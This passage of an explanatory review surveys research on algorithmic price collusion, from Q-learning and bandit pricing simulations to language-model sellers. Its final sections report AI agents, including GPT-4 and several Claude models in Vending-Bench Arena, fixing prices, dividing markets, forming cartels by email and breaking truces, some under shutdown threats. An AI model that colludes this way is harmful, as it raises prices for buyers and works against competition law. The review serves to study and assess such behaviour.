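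Coupling can also divide a market between sellers. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers whose programs chose which of three search keywords to bid on. Each advertiser does best by bidding on all three, whatever the other does. But in 18 of 50 simulations, each program learned not to bid on the keyword for the other's brand, which doubled both advertisers' expected payoffs. An auction house can make this less likely by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won, as Google does in its display advertising auctions. The programs can then calculate what other bids would have earned.

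### Which algorithms end up at high prices

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies a simpler and widely used family called bandit algorithms. A bandit algorithm records each action's average payoff and balances choosing the best action against trying the others. Two of these algorithms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without any information about the game or the other player.

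The outcome depends on how often the two happen to make the same choice. In the two-price market, let h be the share of a program's high-price rounds in which its rival also charged 2. Let l be the share of its low-price rounds in which its rival also charged 0.50. The program's average profit is then h at the high price and 1.25 − 0.625l at the low price, so the high price looks better if

h + 0.625l > 1.25

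If the rival's choices are unrelated to the program's own, h and l add up to 1, so the left side can't exceed 1 and the high price never looks better. If h and l are equal, the high price looks better once the rival matches more than 77 percent of the program's choices. Douglas and colleagues prove that defection looks better in any prisoner's dilemma if the players' choices are uncorrelated.

Randomness in the algorithms breaks this correlation. Two bandit algorithms that keep exploring at a fixed rate do not end up preferring the high price in the long run. But a firm in a stable market has a good reason not to use such an algorithm, because the algorithm never stops wasting rounds on inferior prices.

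If exploration fades or stops, the outcome depends on luck. In the simplest case, both algorithms choose prices at random for a set number of rounds and then commit to the price with the higher average payoff. If they explore for only one round, there is a 25 percent chance that both try the high price and commit to it, since neither has any evidence about the low one. The chance that both commit to the high price shrinks exponentially as they explore for longer.

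Two identical bandit algorithms that make no random choices always end up at the high price. The best-known examples are upper confidence bound algorithms, which add a bonus to the average payoff of any action they have rarely tried and choose the action with the highest total. Two copies that start alike receive the same payoffs and keep making the same choices, so neither collects data on what happens when their prices differ. Douglas and colleagues find that a little randomness, for instance in how the algorithms break ties, may not be enough to prevent this.

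The result for fixed exploration seems to contradict Banchio and Mantegazza, whose programs kept cooperating while exploring in 10 percent of rounds. The results probably differ because the two kinds of program weight past profits differently. A bandit averages over its whole history, so its estimates eventually settle, and after that only independent random choices vary. A Q-learning program with a fixed learning rate gives more weight to recent profits, so its estimates keep swinging, and two such programs can keep switching prices at nearly the same time.

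These results complicate a proposal by the economists Brown and MacKay to ban pricing algorithms that respond to competitors' prices. Douglas and colleagues note that bandits can reach high prices without data on those prices. A ban on any use of rivals' prices would also rule out exact counterfactual updating, which led to competitive prices in the simulations of Asker and colleagues. Asker and colleagues' simpler method would still be possible, since it uses only the seller's own sales.

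### How long the high prices last

Programs that can remember prices may also keep charging high ones without punishing anyone. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies Q-learning sellers that see the previous round's prices. The sellers explore for a limited time, favouring prices with higher estimated value, and afterwards always charge the price with the highest estimated value. Roughly, they keep charging a high price forever if, when exploration ends, their estimates for all other prices are lower than the profit it brings.

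Chica and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the probability of this kind of lock-in. All estimates start at zero. If every seller happens to charge the same high price in every exploration round, the estimate for that price rises, the others stay at zero, and no seller ever tries undercutting. The probability of lock-in is therefore at least the probability of this coincidence.

That limit can be extremely low. If two sellers chose among 15 prices at random, the chance that both would pick one particular price ten times in a row is about 3 in 10²⁴. Favouring prices with higher estimates raises the chance, and lock-in can also happen in other ways. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in can happen, but not that it is common. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so lock-in doesn't by itself favour high prices over low ones. Chica and colleagues classify this kind of lock-in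 as spurious collusion, because the sellers have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable.

If exploration never stops, high prices may eventually disappear. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study markets in which the cheaper of two sellers makes all the sales. Without exploration, two memoryless Q-learning programs can keep charging any shared price forever. With rare but permanent exploration, they almost always charge the competitive price in the long run, but the time they take to reach it grows faster than exponentially as the discount factor rises.

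The delay comes from how Q-learning values future profit. Suppose both sellers in the two-price market charge 2 and the discount factor is 0.95. The estimate for charging 2 is then 1 / 0.05, or 20. If a program could also try a price of 0.10, it would earn only 0.29 in that round. But its estimate for 0.10 would move towards 0.29 + 0.95 × 20, or 19.29, because the update includes the discounted value of returning to 2 afterwards. Exploration can therefore make a very unprofitable price look almost as good as the best one. When a program later switches to such a price, it earns much less than estimated and jumps back to a higher price, which interrupts the undercutting that would otherwise lead to competition.

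Xu and Zhao also question Banchio and Mantegazza's calculations. In simulations of the shared-pool game, cutting exploration from 10 percent to 0.001 percent of rounds made cooperation rarer when the pool grew by a factor of 1.6 or less. Banchio and Mantegazza's theory predicts the opposite, which Xu and Zhao attribute to its assumption that the programs revise their estimates in tiny steps and stay perfectly symmetric. In the simulations, small differences between the programs build up until both defect, and they rarely return to cooperating. Coupling may therefore be a slow failure to learn rather than a stable state, though buyers would still face high prices if it lasted longer than the market.

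### High prices from programs that learn well

In most of these cases, the high prices depend on poor learning. A memoryless program could earn more by undercutting but doesn't. Calvano and colleagues expected firms to discard such programs.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that high prices require neither threats nor poor learning. In their model, one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run earns on average about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's prices. The algorithm sees those prices and can calculate what other prices of its own would have earned, so it doesn't have the knowledge gap that causes coupling. A second seller then chooses prices to earn as much as possible against this algorithm. It can do this by drawing prices at random from a fixed distribution.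 Because these prices don't depend on what the first seller charges, they can't serve as a threat.

Suppose production costs nothing and buyers take one unit from the cheaper seller, at any price up to 1. If the second seller never changed its price, the algorithm would learn to charge slightly less and take the whole market, whether that price was 1 or much lower.

The second seller does better by mixing its prices. Suppose that the chance of its price being at least p is 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. If the algorithm charges p, it sells with probability 0.37/p and earns 0.37 on average, whichever price in this range it picks. It therefore gains nothing by charging a low price, and a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 its best choice. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and it also earns about 0.37 on average. (The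 exact figure is 1/e, the value that earns the second seller the most.)

Buyers in this example pay about 0.74 on average, compared with nearly zero under competition and 1 under monopoly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find numerically that prices in their model reach at least this share of the monopoly price, although they can only prove a smaller share. Prices end up high as long as the second seller earns at least what it would by pricing at random, even if it doesn't find the best distribution.

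The result also holds in equilibrium. Some no-regret algorithms meet a stricter standard called no swap regret, meaning they could not have earned appreciably more by replacing every use of one price with another. If the first seller uses one of these algorithms, the second can draw its prices from a fixed distribution that leaves neither seller able to gain by switching to any other algorithm. Both sellers are then optimizing, so poor learning can't explain the high prices.

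However, this depends on the sellers using different methods. If both use algorithms with no swap regret, prices become competitive. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that the same happens with many common no-regret algorithms in the simple market where the cheaper seller makes every sale.

The second seller's restraint is also strategic, even though the seller makes no threats. It could earn more in any one round by slightly undercutting the algorithm, but it would lose by doing this all the time because the algorithm would learn to charge less too. That reaction isn't punishment by Dorner's test, since it serves the algorithm's own short-run profit.

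### Is this collusion?

All these cases count as collusion under the outcome definition, but memoryless programs can't collude under Harrington's conduct definition. Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is still a form of collusion, because its outcomes look the same as those of sellers who punish price cuts but observe each other imperfectly.

An experimenter may be able to tell whether high prices depend on a threat of punishment by forcing one program to cut its price. If one of the two programs that settled on 2 in the first example is forced to charge 0.50 for a single round, it earns 1.25 instead of 1. Its rival earns nothing, which lowers the rival's estimate for the high price from 1 to 0.90. That is still above its estimate of 0.79 for the low price, so the rival charges 2 again in the next round. The price cut is profitable, and the rival does not punish it. When Calvano and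 colleagues forced cuts on programs that remembered prices, nearly all of the cuts lost money.

Douglas and colleagues use "collusion" for convenience but say they don't mean anticompetitive collusion. They point out that their bandits provide none of the further evidence of an agreement that American courts often look for, such as actions against a firm's own interest. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest instead that the definition of algorithmic collusion may have to include strategies without explicit threats. Their case for a broader definition is stronger, because sellers have no reason to abandon the algorithms they describe.

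Coupled programs charge high prices without regard for each other and without a plan. In the two-price market, undercutting raises a seller's profit by 0.25 and lowers its rival's by 1, so a seller with a regard for its rival (λ) of more than 0.25 would also keep charging 2. If the sellers learned what undercutting earns, the coupled programs would switch to 0.50, while the seller with regard for its rival would still charge 2, as would a patient, selfish seller that expected retaliation.

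## Are the simulated results an artifact of how the programs are run?

Critics suspect that programs with memory charge high prices because of how they learn, as coupled programs without memory do. If so, the simulations of Calvano and colleagues reflect the researchers' choices more than what selfish sellers would do. The objections concern the length of training, exploration, the changing behaviour of rivals, the test for punishment, unfamiliar markets and the timing of price changes.

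### Hundreds of thousands of rounds

Den Boer and colleagues compare how long the programs take to settle with how heavily the simulation discounts future profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, a dollar earned in round 165 is worth about 0.02 cents at the start. Everything a seller earns after that round adds less than 0.1 percent to its total discounted profit. The programs need at least 400,000 rounds to settle, so a seller with this discount factor gains practically nothing from the high prices its program eventually learns.

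In the first 165 rounds, the programs choose prices at random almost every time. This is profitable because 13 of the 15 permitted prices are above the competitive one. Two sellers that always priced at random would have an index of 0.50. When den Boer and colleagues centred the list of permitted prices on the competitive price instead, random pricing earned 0.1723 per round, for an index of −0.44. Early profits therefore depend on the price list, not on what the programs have learned.

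Real sellers may be far more patient. A discount factor of 0.9999 fits a firm that resets its prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent. At 0.999975, profits still matter after 400,000 rounds. But in a version of the market with two prices, the share of runs that ended in a collusive equilibrium fell towards zero as the discount factor approached 1, even when exploration faded more slowly.

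A firm would also need a reason to choose Q-learning. Den Boer and colleagues tested it against Exp3, a standard algorithm that favours prices with higher past earnings. They calculated the index from discounted profit over the whole run, including the learning period. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning programs scored 0.49 each. A seller that switched to Exp3 raised its own score to 0.62 and cut its rival's to 0.26. If both switched, both scored 0.37. So the choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma too, and Q-learning is the cooperative move. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov, in *Collusion by mistake*, likewise find that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit programs that seem to collude.

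In the version published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues add that the sellers must use the same algorithm, with the same settings and price list, and start it at the same moment. They think this much coordination would probably require an explicit cartel agreement.

These are good reasons to doubt that firms will drift into collusion by installing Q-learning, but they don't show that the strategies the programs end up with aren't collusive. They also don't apply equally to every algorithm. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?*, cite work by Frick in which actor-critic algorithms, which learn a pricing rule and estimates of its value at the same time, learned to collude much faster than Q-learning. But to finish within 165 rounds, an algorithm would have to learn more than 2,400 times as fast as Q-learning.

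### A rival that keeps changing

The proof that Q-learning finds the best strategy assumes that the program's environment is fixed, which it isn't when a rival is also learning. It also assumes that the program tries every price in every situation infinitely often, as Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) note in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*. In Calvano and colleagues' main example, exploration fades so quickly that each program makes only about 250,000 random choices, however long it runs.

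To see what the programs are meant to learn, den Boer and colleagues allowed only the competitive price and the monopoly price. A strategy then specifies one of these prices for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies, few enough to check them all.

Only three pairs of strategies can be equilibria, and in each pair both sellers use the same strategy. The three strategies are always charging the low price, grim trigger, and win-stay, lose-shift. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a seller charges the high price if the two sellers' last prices were the same and the low price if they were different. If both sellers use it and one cuts its price, both charge the low price for one round and then return to the high one.

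Which of these strategies are equilibria depends on how often the programs still choose at random. At first, always charging the low price is the only equilibrium. Grim trigger becomes one when random choices fall below 52 percent of rounds, which happened after 6,633 rounds in the simulation. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes one below 29 percent, which happened after 12,308 rounds. The programs therefore could not have settled on a collusive equilibrium in the first 6,633 rounds.

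In 41 percent of 1,000 runs, both programs ended up using win-stay, lose-shift. Both ended up using grim trigger in 2.4 percent and charging the low price in 3.6 percent. The other 53 percent of runs did not end in an equilibrium. Yet by the end, both programs were charging the high price about 75 percent of the time, so collusive equilibria can't account for all the high prices.

Den Boer and colleagues are right to conclude that the programs do not systematically learn to collude, if "systematically" means nearly always. But 92 percent of the runs that reached an equilibrium reached a collusive one. In the market with 15 prices, both programs were playing best replies in about half of the sessions. Without a convergence guarantee, researchers cannot count on a given pair of programs to reach an equilibrium, but they can check whether it did.

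### Too little exploration?

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated programs that buy and sell a storable good, with an application to electricity batteries. The programs received only past market prices and their own payoffs, and they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that imperfect exploration, rather than great sophistication, could be the cause.

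In the two-price simulations of den Boer and colleagues, collusion becomes more common among programs with memory as they explore more. If too little exploration fully explained collusion, it should become rarer. The first column of the table follows from how quickly exploration fades.

| Random choices per program over the whole run | Runs ending in grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|
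| About 100 | 1% |
| About 1,000 | 16% |
| About 10,000 | 46% |
| About 100,000 | 54% |
| About 1 million | 55% |

Den Boer and colleagues use these figures to show that speeding up the learning reduces collusion. The figures are also evidence against the idea that programs with memory collude only because they explore too little.

Calvano and colleagues accept that some high prices come from poor exploration, and in their 2023 reply they try to separate these cases from the rest. They call collusion genuine if a reward-punishment scheme sustains the high prices, and spurious if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more. They compared two ways of exploring in a market where two sellers offer identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make, and buyers will pay up to 2.

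Programs that use random exploration start with neutral estimates and try prices at random, less and less often. Programs that use optimistic initialization, as Asker and colleagues' did, always charge the price that looks best, and try others only because their initial estimates are inflated. They may therefore stop trying a price after a few bad results, even if it would do well once their rival's behaviour has changed.

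Programs without memory can't punish anyone. With random exploration, their prices almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost, but with optimistic initialization they settled much higher. The same difference appeared when programs could remember the last round but gave almost no weight to future profit, so no threat could deter them.

Programs that explored at random charged high prices only if they had memory and gave enough weight to the future, which are conditions under which the theory of repeated games allows collusion. If careless exploration had caused the high prices, programs that were impatient or had no memory should also have charged them. The most patient programs earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit, and when the researchers forced a program to cut its price, its rivals punished it.

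But random exploration doesn't always prevent spurious collusion. Some of Conjeaud and colleagues' memoryless programs kept prices high even though they explored at random at a constant rate. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, random exploration delayed competition by inflating the programs' estimates of unprofitable prices. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one of two memoryless programs from trying such prices, competition arrived in a manageable time. The outcome therefore depends on which prices the programs explore as well as how often they explore.

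### What if firms choose how much to explore?

Researchers normally fix the exploration rate, but a firm could choose its own. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, models two firms that each pick a constant rate and then leave pricing to memoryless Q-learning programs. Conjeaud proves that in every equilibrium without randomized choices, both firms earn more than the competitive profit, even though they could explore enough to discover that undercutting pays, which would end the high prices.

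The proof depends on how a program that never explores responds to one that does. Suppose they can charge only 1.47 or 1.92. The explorer will eventually charge 1.47 for many rounds in a row. This lowers the other program's estimate of the value of charging 1.92 until it switches to 1.47 for good. The explorer then learns that 1.47 is also its own best price, but it keeps trying 1.92 at random. If it explores in 10 percent of rounds, it charges 1.92 in 5 percent of all rounds. It earns an average of 0.2177 per round, less than the competitive profit of 0.2229, while the program that never explores earns 0.2302.

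If neither program explores, both earn at least the competitive profit in the long run. For some initial estimates they stay at the high price forever, so their expected profit is above the competitive level. A firm that earns the competitive profit or less can therefore always do better by turning exploration off, so no such outcome can be an equilibrium.

Conjeaud also simulated the standard market with 15 prices and found two equilibria. In one, neither firm explores. In the other, both explore more than would maximize their combined profit, because a program that explores more learns sooner that undercutting is profitable and can exploit its rival for a while. This competition reduces the firms' profits, but not to the competitive level.

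The theorem shows that selfish firms won't necessarily choose exploration rates that end high prices, but it doesn't answer den Boer and colleagues' objections. The firms in the model care only about average profit in the very long run, so slow learning doesn't reduce their payoff. They can change the exploration rate but can't switch to another algorithm. And since the programs have no memory, their high prices aren't collusion under Harrington's definition.

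### Punishment only in appearance

Calvano and colleagues' main test for punishment was to force one program to cut its price and watch what followed. Den Boer and colleagues use an example with two prices to show that a pair of strategies can pass this test without being an equilibrium. In the example, both sellers charge the high price except after seller 1 has undercut seller 2, when both charge the low price.

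If an experimenter forces seller 1 to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next round and then return to the high one, as they would if seller 2 were punishing the cut and then forgiving it. Seller 1 loses overall from the cut if its discount factor is above 0.27. But seller 1 never responds when seller 2 undercuts it, so seller 2 could undercut in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375. Seller 2 keeps its price high only because it hasn't learned that undercutting would earn it more.

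Forcing seller 2 to cut its price would have exposed the problem, because that cut would have been profitable. If such lopsided pairs were common, about half of all forced cuts should be profitable, since each program is equally likely to end up in either role. In the sessions of Calvano and colleagues that settled at 1.78, only 1 to 4 percent were. The example shows that one forced cut can mislead, but it is unlikely to explain their results. Den Boer and colleagues also want tests with permanent price changes, since a program might punish a single cut but fail to respond properly to a lasting one.

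Epivent and Lambin (2024) raised another doubt in *On algorithmic collusion and reward-punishment schemes*. As Conjeaud and colleagues summarize their findings, Q-learning programs punish price rises as well as price cuts, even when the learned prices are below the competitive level. A seller has no reason to deter a rival from raising its price, since the rise sends the seller more customers, and prices below the competitive level yield no collusive profit to protect. Low prices after a disturbance may therefore be the programs' general reaction to an unusual situation.

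Calvano and colleagues reply that the collusion is still genuine, because even grim trigger strategies can punish departures in both directions, though they admit they are puzzled that programs learn this by trial and error. Their reply is sound, since punishing price rises does not make price cuts profitable. But after Epivent and Lambin's finding, a drop in prices after a departure is weak evidence of collusion by itself. The case for genuine collusion has to rest on the losses that price cuts bring, on checks of whether each program's strategy is a best reply to its rivals', and on the disappearance of high prices when programs have no memory of past prices or give little weight to future profits.

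### Outside the training environment

Calvano and colleagues suggested that firms could avoid the long learning period by training their programs in advance. A program trained this way then faces rivals and customers that were not part of its training. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested whether programs still collude under these conditions. They suspected that the programs overfit, meaning that they learn peculiarities of the training data instead of patterns that hold more widely.

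They trained pairs of programs in the same kind of market, with 20 permitted prices and the same learning rate and speed of exploration as in Calvano and colleagues' main example. They then fixed the programs' strategies and either paired each program with a rival from a different training run or changed the market's parameters. Collusion consistently broke down. The programs mostly charged the one-round competitive prices, particularly when the new market was nearly identical to the old one, and collusion did not return in later rounds. Programs that kept learning could return to collusion, but only after many more rounds.

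This agrees with Calvano and colleagues' finding that their own programs, when paired with new rivals, relearned high prices much faster than they had first learned them. Relearning could still take too long, however. Even 10,000 rounds would take 27 years for a firm that sets prices daily, though only five weeks for one that changes them every five minutes.

Den Boer and colleagues add that a firm can't learn what its customers want without selling to them, so training a program in advance, though faster, may leave it unable to collude with the rivals it actually meets. Learning in the market avoids this problem but can take too long to be worthwhile.

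Eschenbaum and colleagues found a way to make high prices carry over to some new markets. They restricted each program to basing its price on its own previous price and not on its rival's. This forced the programs to learn simpler patterns that were less specific to one rival. However, a program with a fixed strategy of this kind can't respond to a rival's price cut. The high prices that carry over are therefore not collusion under the conduct definition, although buyers still pay them.

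Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. Overfitting doesn't make the original collusion spurious, since the threats between two programs can work even if they depend on each program's learned behavior.

### Repricing at different moments

In most of these simulations, both sellers reset their prices at the same instant. Bidders in real repeated auctions also act simultaneously, and Western Australia requires petrol stations to change their prices together once a day. Online shops usually reprice at different times, since a change in stock or a burst of visitors may prompt only one seller to act. Repricer, a company that sells pricing software, advises clients to make their most aggressive moves when competitors are off duty.

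Conjeaud and colleagues tested whether this matters in the standard two-seller market. Price changes occur at random times, and when one program resets its price, the other also resets its own with probability q. At q = 1 they always reprice together, and at q = 0 they reprice independently. The researchers compared three kinds of program. One has no memory and receives no prices, another receives the average price its rival has charged since the program's own last change, and the third receives the rival's current price.

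Memoryless programs needed simultaneous price changes to keep prices high. When q was zero, the index was about as low as under competition, and it rose with q at any given rate of exploration. Conjeaud and colleagues treat an index below 0.043 as non-collusive because the gaps in the price list alone could raise a one-round equilibrium to that level.

Coupling depends on both programs moving away from low prices at the same moment. If only one reprices, it raises its price while the other's stays low, so it loses customers and soon learns to go back to the low price. In a two-price example, Conjeaud and colleagues had two programs reprice together 100,000 times, and the programs alternated between high and low prices. Once the programs switched to separate schedules, they stopped returning to high prices together and charged the low price most of the time.

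Programs that knew only the rival's average price also needed a high q to collude. At low values of q, the researchers found hardly any reward-punishment schemes, and the index was barely above what random pricing would give. Random pricing scores 0.50 on Calvano and colleagues' price list, so the index may still have been well above zero, and buyers could face high prices even though the programs had not learned to collude.

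Programs that could see the rival's current price kept a very high index even at q = 0. Conjeaud and colleagues looked for punishment by comparing these programs' reactions to forced price cuts with those of untrained programs. The trained programs' reactions formed a distinct group at every value of q. The evidence comes from only ten runs at each value, but it fits Klein's earlier simulations, in which two sellers never changed prices at the same time and each could see the other's current price. Separate schedules therefore don't prevent collusion if each program can detect whether its rival has undercut it.

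### Which results survive

One sound counterexample is enough to show that collusion doesn't require a cooperative disposition. A forecast that pricing software will collude in real markets needs much more evidence, because the result has to hold with unfamiliar rivals, on a useful timescale and under ordinary market conditions. The objections weaken the forecast far more than they weaken the counterexample.

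| Objection | What it undermines | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Learning takes too long | The claim that firms would profit from adopting Q-learning | The collusive strategies that some programs eventually learn |
| The rival keeps changing | The claim that programs reliably reach an equilibrium | The runs, about half, in which both programs end up playing best replies |
| The programs explore too little | High prices from many programs that lack memory or patience | High prices from patient programs with memory, which persist when they explore more |
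| The punishment is only apparent | Conclusions drawn only from how prices move after a forced cut | Evidence that price cuts lose money and that high prices depend on memory and patience |
| The programs overfit | The claim that programs trained separately would collude when they meet | Collusion between programs that have learned together |
| Real sellers reprice at different times | Coupling between memoryless programs, and collusion between programs that know only average prices | Collusion between programs that see each other's current prices |

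## Do language models told only to maximize profit collude?

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn everything from their own sales. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, start with a great deal of knowledge about prices and competitors. Developers first train them to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, then adjust them so that people rate their answers highly. A firm can put such a model in charge of its prices just by describing the job in writing, so the objection that learning takes too long mostly doesn't apply.

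A Q-learning program's formula contains only its own profit, but a user can only instruct a language model to maximize profit, so it is harder to know what the model is pursuing. Its training text includes both economics textbooks and many examples of people being fair and returning favours, and either could influence the prices it sets.

### The standard market again

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, to set prices for both sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each copy of GPT-4 received its production cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and up to 100 rounds of data on both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. The model has no memory between rounds, so it also wrote notes on its plans and insights to read in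 the next round. The two copies could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had no competitor. Two of three trial runs with Anthropic's Claude 2.1 stopped early because the model refused to set prices. It wrote in one refusal that its advice might "take advantage of consumers". Training can thus give a model something like regard for buyers, and choosing models that are good at monopoly pricing excludes models with that trait.

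The researchers compared two prompts, here called the profitability prompt and the undercutting prompt. Both made long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and told the model to explore different strategies. The profitability prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt suggested risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

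Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times. With the undercutting prompt, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. The average profit corresponds to a collusion index of 0.55. With the profitability prompt, prices were substantially higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The undercutting prompt gave the model no new information. When fresh copies were asked whether undercutting usually increases sales, they answered yes 20 times out of 20 with either prompt.

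Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated, when one product was better than the other, and when the sellers used different prompts. With different prompts, the seller told to undercut charged less and earned more than its rival. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model. The average price was 1.79, but the index was only 0.43. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would have had an index of 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between sellers, rounds or runs.

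### Fear of price wars

The models' notes offer evidence about why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues split the plans from the GPT-4 runs into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. A program that compares meanings classed 221 of these as closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and 60 percent of those came from runs with the profitability prompt.

A model's written plans may not affect its prices, so the researchers tested whether they do. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a new plan such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war", and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. When the new plan recommended undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the original notes can't by itself explain why prices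 moved in opposite directions. The effect is small compared with the 0.22 by which prices exceeded the competitive level under the undercutting prompt, but it came from changing the notes for a single round.

The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker. When a rival's price fell by 0.10, a seller with the profitability prompt lowered its next price by about 0.01, and one with the undercutting prompt by about 0.002. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme. However, a seller that considered only the current round would match roughly 40 percent of such a cut, so these responses are smaller than ordinary competition would produce. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test because it would show whether the cut is profitable. GPT-4's high prices are clearly a collusive outcome, but it is less certain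 that the sellers behaved collusively to reach them.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each leaving a product to the other. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same model produce two goods for 50 rounds. The models had to maximize total profit, didn't know how many rounds there would be, and couldn't communicate. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity. In the main version, each seller could make one of the goods for 40 per unit and the other for 50.

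If the sellers compete, then both produce both goods, each good sells for 63.33, and each seller earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good and charges the monopoly price of 70, each earns 1,800 and buyers' surplus falls to 67 percent of its competitive level. In a run with GPT-4.1, the sellers divided the goods completely and buyers' surplus fell to 73 percent of its competitive level, close to the 67 percent under full collusion.

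A seller that returned to its rival's good for one round could earn an extra 200 by producing 20 units, which would cost the rival 600. A selfish seller should forgo this gain if it expects retaliation and its discount factor is at least 0.36. A seller that expected no retaliation would stay out entirely only if it valued its rival's profit at least two thirds as much as its own. Lin and colleagues report that sellers never returned to a good they had given up, and infer that the models understood returning would provoke retaliation. But the models may simply have stopped testing whether returning would be profitable, just as some Q-learning programs stop testing low prices.

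Specializing is partly efficient, since even competing sellers would each make 64 percent of the good they produce more cheaply. Efficiency can't be the main reason for the specialization, because GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. Lin and colleagues tested six models and found that many could divide the market, but only a few also restricted output enough to hurt buyers.

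### When sellers can talk

Language models that can message each other can explicitly agree to collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metal market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. Each lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers. In each of 30 rounds, sellers named asking prices, buyers made bids, and the auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each seller could sell one lot per round. The instructions told sellers to secure "maximum profitability" for their company and didn't suggest colluding.

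In the basic version, each seller could send the others one message per round. Other versions removed the messages, added an overseer that punished collusion, or added a note from the company's chief executive. In the note, the executive told sellers that management was tracking their average sale price and would have them "decommissioned" if they didn't keep healthy margins.

| Version | Average sale price | Sellers' total profit |
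|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and chief executive's note | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could talk, they asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, and their written reasoning showed more attempts to coordinate. But the difference in sale prices with and without messages could be due to chance. Sellers who could talk also earned less on average, though that difference is uncertain too. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 79 when they couldn't talk. They held out for prices that buyers often refused.

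Agrawal and colleagues treat $90, the midpoint between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade, so a price slightly above $90 is weak evidence of collusion. The $96 price that followed the chief executive's note is stronger evidence, but the note rewarded high prices rather than high profit, and sellers who received it didn't earn more.

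*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes another simulated market with an optional chat channel. Each agent's only goal was to maximize its cumulative profit. The post reports that models from every major developer repeatedly used the channel to form cartels. One seller wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

### Cartels among vending machines

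The most elaborate agreements come from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems. Several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. The basic instruction begins "Do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance" and sets the end of the year as the deadline. According to a wiki page titled *Andon Labs*, which cites Anthropic's documentation, the instructions in the version for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also told the agents that they were competing and threatened underperformers with shutdown.

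An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to the summary site Claude World. Futurism quotes it as writing, "My pricing coordination worked!" Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a later model, Opus 4.8, still took part in price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5, also an Anthropic model, was the only one of three models in the Arena to initiate price collusion.

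Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the gap, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails also concerned coordination.

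Some of these agreements didn't last. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of an Arena contest between Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5. All three were buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one.

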